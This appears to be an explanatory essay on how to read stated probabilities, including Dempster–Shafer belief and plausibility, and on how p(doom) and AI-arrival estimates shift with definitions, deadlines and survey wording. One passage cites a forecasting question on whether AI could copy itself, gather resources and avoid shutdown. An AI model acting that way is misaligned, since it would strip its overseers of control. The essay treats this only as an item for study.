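The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the number came from a genetics company's website, which put the risk for people with a mutation in either of two genes at "up to 87%" by age 70. Jolie mentions her faulty gene, but her sentence leaves out "up to" and the age, which is part of the event definition. Dawid asks whether she was right to treat a figure about a group as her own risk. Höltgen answers that she was, as long as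 she understood that it came from a particular method and that another method could have given a different number.

Höltgen's reason is that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone decides which facts about the case to use, and a model, a table or a person turns those facts into a number. Choosing the facts doesn't settle the number, because two mortality tables can give different figures for the same description of a man. Someone also has to choose what counts as the event, such as how much rain must fall and where. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

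This works well for umbrellas, where similar decisions are many and little is at stake. Höltgen concedes that it works less well for a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, because we can't expect forecasts to be calibrated on so small a set. He thinks a method's good record elsewhere still gives some reason to trust it, and suggests more caution when the stakes are high. For an event with no close precedent, it is also hard to say which record is relevant.

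### When ignorance is the main uncertainty

For events with little evidence behind them, Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes reporting two other numbers, called Belief and Plausibility. They come from a branch of mathematics known as Dempster–Shafer theory. Lohn introduces them with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. The evidence divides into three parts that add up to 1:

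- C, the part that supports a star: 1/6
- N, the part that rules out a star: 2/6
- I, the part about which you are ignorant: 3/6

Belief is C, or 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 1 − N, or 4/6, because four sides could have one. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. With no ignorance, all three numbers would be the same.

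The answer of 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If you instead assume that each hidden side has an even chance of having a star, the probability is 5/12, or about 42%. The best argument for reporting Belief and Plausibility is that they don't depend on this assumption. A single probability also doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it. Lohn shows that a probability of 25% could come from an expert with no ignorance, whose Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, or from one with hardly any evidence, whose Belief is 0.1% and whose Plausibility is 99.7%.

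It is less clear how to get these numbers from experts. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% confident of a catastrophe and the other 20%. If the rest of each expert's assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief falls to 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and wants experts to answer separate questions about the evidence for and against a catastrophe, so that analysts don't have to guess what the rest represents.

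Another objection is that a decision may still need one number. Dawid makes the general point that someone who had to bet would have to settle on a specific probability. Suppose a star on the die means rain, and you will take an umbrella if the chance is above Höltgen's break-even point of 25%. Belief, at 17%, is below that point, and Plausibility, at 67%, is above it. You could be cautious and always act on Plausibility, but then you would still be choosing one number. Lohn's advice largely allows for this objection, because he wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability and to add the two questions about evidence.

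For the die, a Belief of 1/6 is a share of the six sides, but an expert who is "17% certain" of a catastrophe has no sides to count. For a probability of 17%, calibration supplies a class of cases, about 17% of which should come true. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always work as limits on the probability, particularly when they combine conflicting evidence, so a Belief of 17% and a Plausibility of 67% do not guarantee a share between the two.

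## Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe and of AI arrival dates

When someone says "my p(doom) is 20%", the number is usually a credence. Calibration gives it a reference class, but "doom" has no fixed definition, unlike the event in an official American rain forecast. People who exchange these numbers often assume that they mean the same thing by "doom".

### What the speaker has to add

Doom can mean that everyone dies, that civilization collapses for good, or that people survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI. Some people also count any future in which humanity achieves only a small part of what it could have. The choice of definition can change a person's p(doom) from near 0 to near 1. If doom means extinction, someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people alive for study could honestly give a p(doom) near 0.

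The probability also depends on the deadline. Some speakers have the next five or ten years in mind, others this century, and others any time. Someone who expects today's methods to stall, but thinks their replacements will be hard to control, might give a probability of 2% by 2035 and 40% by 2100.

A number can also depend on what people do about the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that governments will slow AI down, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if they do and 35% if they don't. The overall probability is then

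0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20%

The same person could put the chance of catastrophe at 20% overall or at 35% assuming no change of policy, without changing any belief. A listener who hears only the 20% can't tell that this person thinks a slowdown would cut the risk from 35% to 5%. Critics of the term "p(doom)" call this fatalistic, because the figure sounds like a fact about the future that nobody can change. Defenders reply that hardly anyone can change the number much alone, which is true of most speakers but less true of a head of government.

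Researchers can avoid the problem by putting the condition in the question. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, did this in its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Someone who thinks this condition is very unlikely can still give a high probability.

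Even with all of this settled, one person may report the probability that their own reasoning leads to, while another adjusts theirs towards the opinions of people they respect. Averaging the adjusted numbers counts some opinions more than once.

Some critics want to drop the term "p(doom)". Its defenders answer that even a rough number distinguishes someone at 0.1% from someone at 50%, a difference that often explains why two people disagree about policy. They add that anyone can ask what the speaker means by doom, and that "I'm worried about AI" is no clearer. The critics' best reply is that "I'm worried" sounds vague enough that listeners know to ask what it means, while "40%" sounds exact, so they may not. If two people both mean extinction this century, different definitions are unlikely to explain why one says 0.1% and the other 50%. But when one says 10% and another says 30%, they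 may only be assuming different deadlines.

People who collect these estimates can also easily leave out the definition of the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates as high as 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" may refer to existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### Different wordings in one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their opinions are now three years old, but the survey remains useful as an experiment because it randomly assigned people to different wordings. Each researcher answered one of three questions about extinction. Nearly all of them also answered a more general question, which asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence"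 will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Outcome | Deadline or condition | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
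| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | High-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 9% |

The second row should not have a higher number than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet the median doubled when the question named loss of control. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large between the means of 1,321 answers to the broader question and 661 to the narrower one, and the smaller 2022 survey had the same two medians. The narrower question probably drew higher answers because a specific story made the disaster easier to imagine.

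The deadline had little effect. Perhaps most respondents thought any catastrophe would come within a century, or perhaps they ignored the deadline.

The strangest result is in the last row, where the mean fell to 9%. That question assumes that very capable AI exists, which ought to raise the risk, if anything, and "extremely bad" sounds at least as broad as the outcomes in the other rows. The mean probably fell because people had to leave room for four other outcomes. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians, but the mean can be 9% or 19% depending on the question.

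A survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found a much larger effect. When college graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When others gave it as "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. People rarely see percentages below 1, so many may say "5%" to mean "very unlikely". But the "1 in X" version also included examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the examples.

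It is unclear how far this applies to experts. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee guessed that the format mattered less to participants in its expert tournament, most of whom already had views or were used to probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still be enormous. In the preprint of their survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers. They note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, and so doubt that more examples of rare risks would radically lower these people's answers.

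The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first question in the table for the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. This difference has several possible causes, because the audience had chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and saw an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded". The question also asked for people's own probabilities, so unlike the rain surveys, it did not test how they would understand someone else's.

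### A 250-fold gap with one definition

If vague wording caused most of the disagreement about AI risk, people who worked from the same definition would come close to agreeing. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a project in April and May 2023 that gave 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants the same question. They had to estimate the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that one of these things happens:

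- humanity goes extinct;
- world economic output falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there for at least a million years, beginning before 2100;
- the human population falls below 1 million and stays there for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

At the start, the skeptics' median was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, still about a 170-fold difference. The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. Both groups thought that AI better than humans at almost all economically relevant thinking would probably exist by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group.

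The organizers had recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the factor of 250 doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general. Lohn uses that gap to introduce disagreement about AI risk, and suggests that imprecise terms may cause some of it. This study is a poor example of that, because it specified the event and the date. The participants could still have meant different things by "probability", but nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, who are used to giving numbers that others can score. Later in the brief, Lohn calls the 25% a probability of "extinction", which leaves out the two kinds of collapse.

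Josh Rosenberg explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team had wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but could not find satisfactory rules for deciding whether either had happened. Under the exact definition they used instead, a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of people would not count if the economy stayed large. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey could have counted that future as severe disempowerment, so their 5% and the skeptics' 0.12% are probabilities of different events.

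The same participants' forecasts were much closer on a question that extended the deadline to a thousand years and added outcomes such as AI halving the population or making people's lives very unhappy. The skeptics' median probability was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong and how badly. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

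The two groups disagreed partly about the reference class. The skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group reasoned from what happened when more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Defining doom more carefully can't settle which history is the better guide, and the participants didn't expect the next few years to settle it either. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

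### When advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline probability is the probability that AI reaches a stated level of capability by a stated date. The deadline is explicit, but the description of the capability is a weak point. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when high-level machine intelligence would exist, defined as when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, by the same standard of better and cheaper. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first capability by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

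An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off.

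The predicted dates also depended on the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the probability of arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the rest gave the probability of arrival within fixed numbers of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second.

The team calculated the "50% by 2047" by fitting a curve to each researcher's three answers and averaging the curves, so it is not the share of researchers who expected the machines by then. The average could be 50% even if no researcher held that credence, for example if half were certain that the machines would exist by 2047 and half were certain that they would not.

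Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a 50% figure that is a share of people. Half of a group of volunteer forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as in the 2023 survey, by 2030. Most were newer to AI, and three-quarters gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, so they were far from a typical sample of AI researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave a median probability of 80% that most members of the institute's own panel would agree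 before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this would happen, their median year for it was 2050.

An expert who gave both medians would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% × 50%), so the summary "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" would overstate it. On the same assumption, the panel's median date for a 75% chance of AGI was 2065, which makes 60% overall. This expert would therefore reach an even chance only in the late 2050s.

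Making the panel's agreement part of the event lets the institute score the forecasts later, but it can also confuse people. In an earlier round, the institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected after readers pointed out the mistake. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. That panelist should expect 26% of the panel to choose it. People who thought a 30% chance of rain meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain made the reverse mistake, taking a probability for a share of forecasters.

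Some percentages about AI have a reference class whose members anyone can count. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. The 80% is the share of tasks of about that length that the model completes. A 50% time horizon refers to longer tasks, of which the model completes half. The reference class is tasks like METR's, so the figure may not hold for all the work programmers do.

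The institute's panel also forecast this measure, and the median expert gave a 50% probability that by 2030 a model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The 80% is a share of tasks, which METR can check by counting, while the 50% is a degree of belief about a single event.

A date can also come from a model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version was based on METR's time horizons. According to the update, nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, so the new version adds other methods, including one based on how much AI speeds up engineers. Switching methods can change the forecast even when nothing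 about AI has changed, so anyone quoting the result should say which version of the model produced it.

### One published figure, written out in full

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, AI researchers "estimate a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The number comes from the third row of the table above. With the missing details restored, the statement might read:

In October 2023, 655 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues each estimated the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within the next 100 years. The average answer was 14.4%, and at least half answered 5% or less. The researchers were not told what to assume about future laws or safety work.

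The short version gives the deadline and identifies the figure as a mean, but it omits disempowerment and the median. Disempowerment may account for much of the 14.4%, since the survey did not ask about extinction separately. Without the median, readers can't tell that a minority with high estimates raised the average. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which is another reason not to treat the figure as the opinion of the whole field.

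The survey did not specify how much power humanity would have to lose for the disempowerment to count as severe, so two researchers with the same expectations could have given different answers. The long version also gives no reference class. Calibration supplies one for each researcher's own answer, but not for the 14.4%, which is an average that possibly none of them gave. The missing assumption about policy matters most to a government deciding whether to regulate AI. It would need one probability with regulation and another without, but the survey asked for only one.
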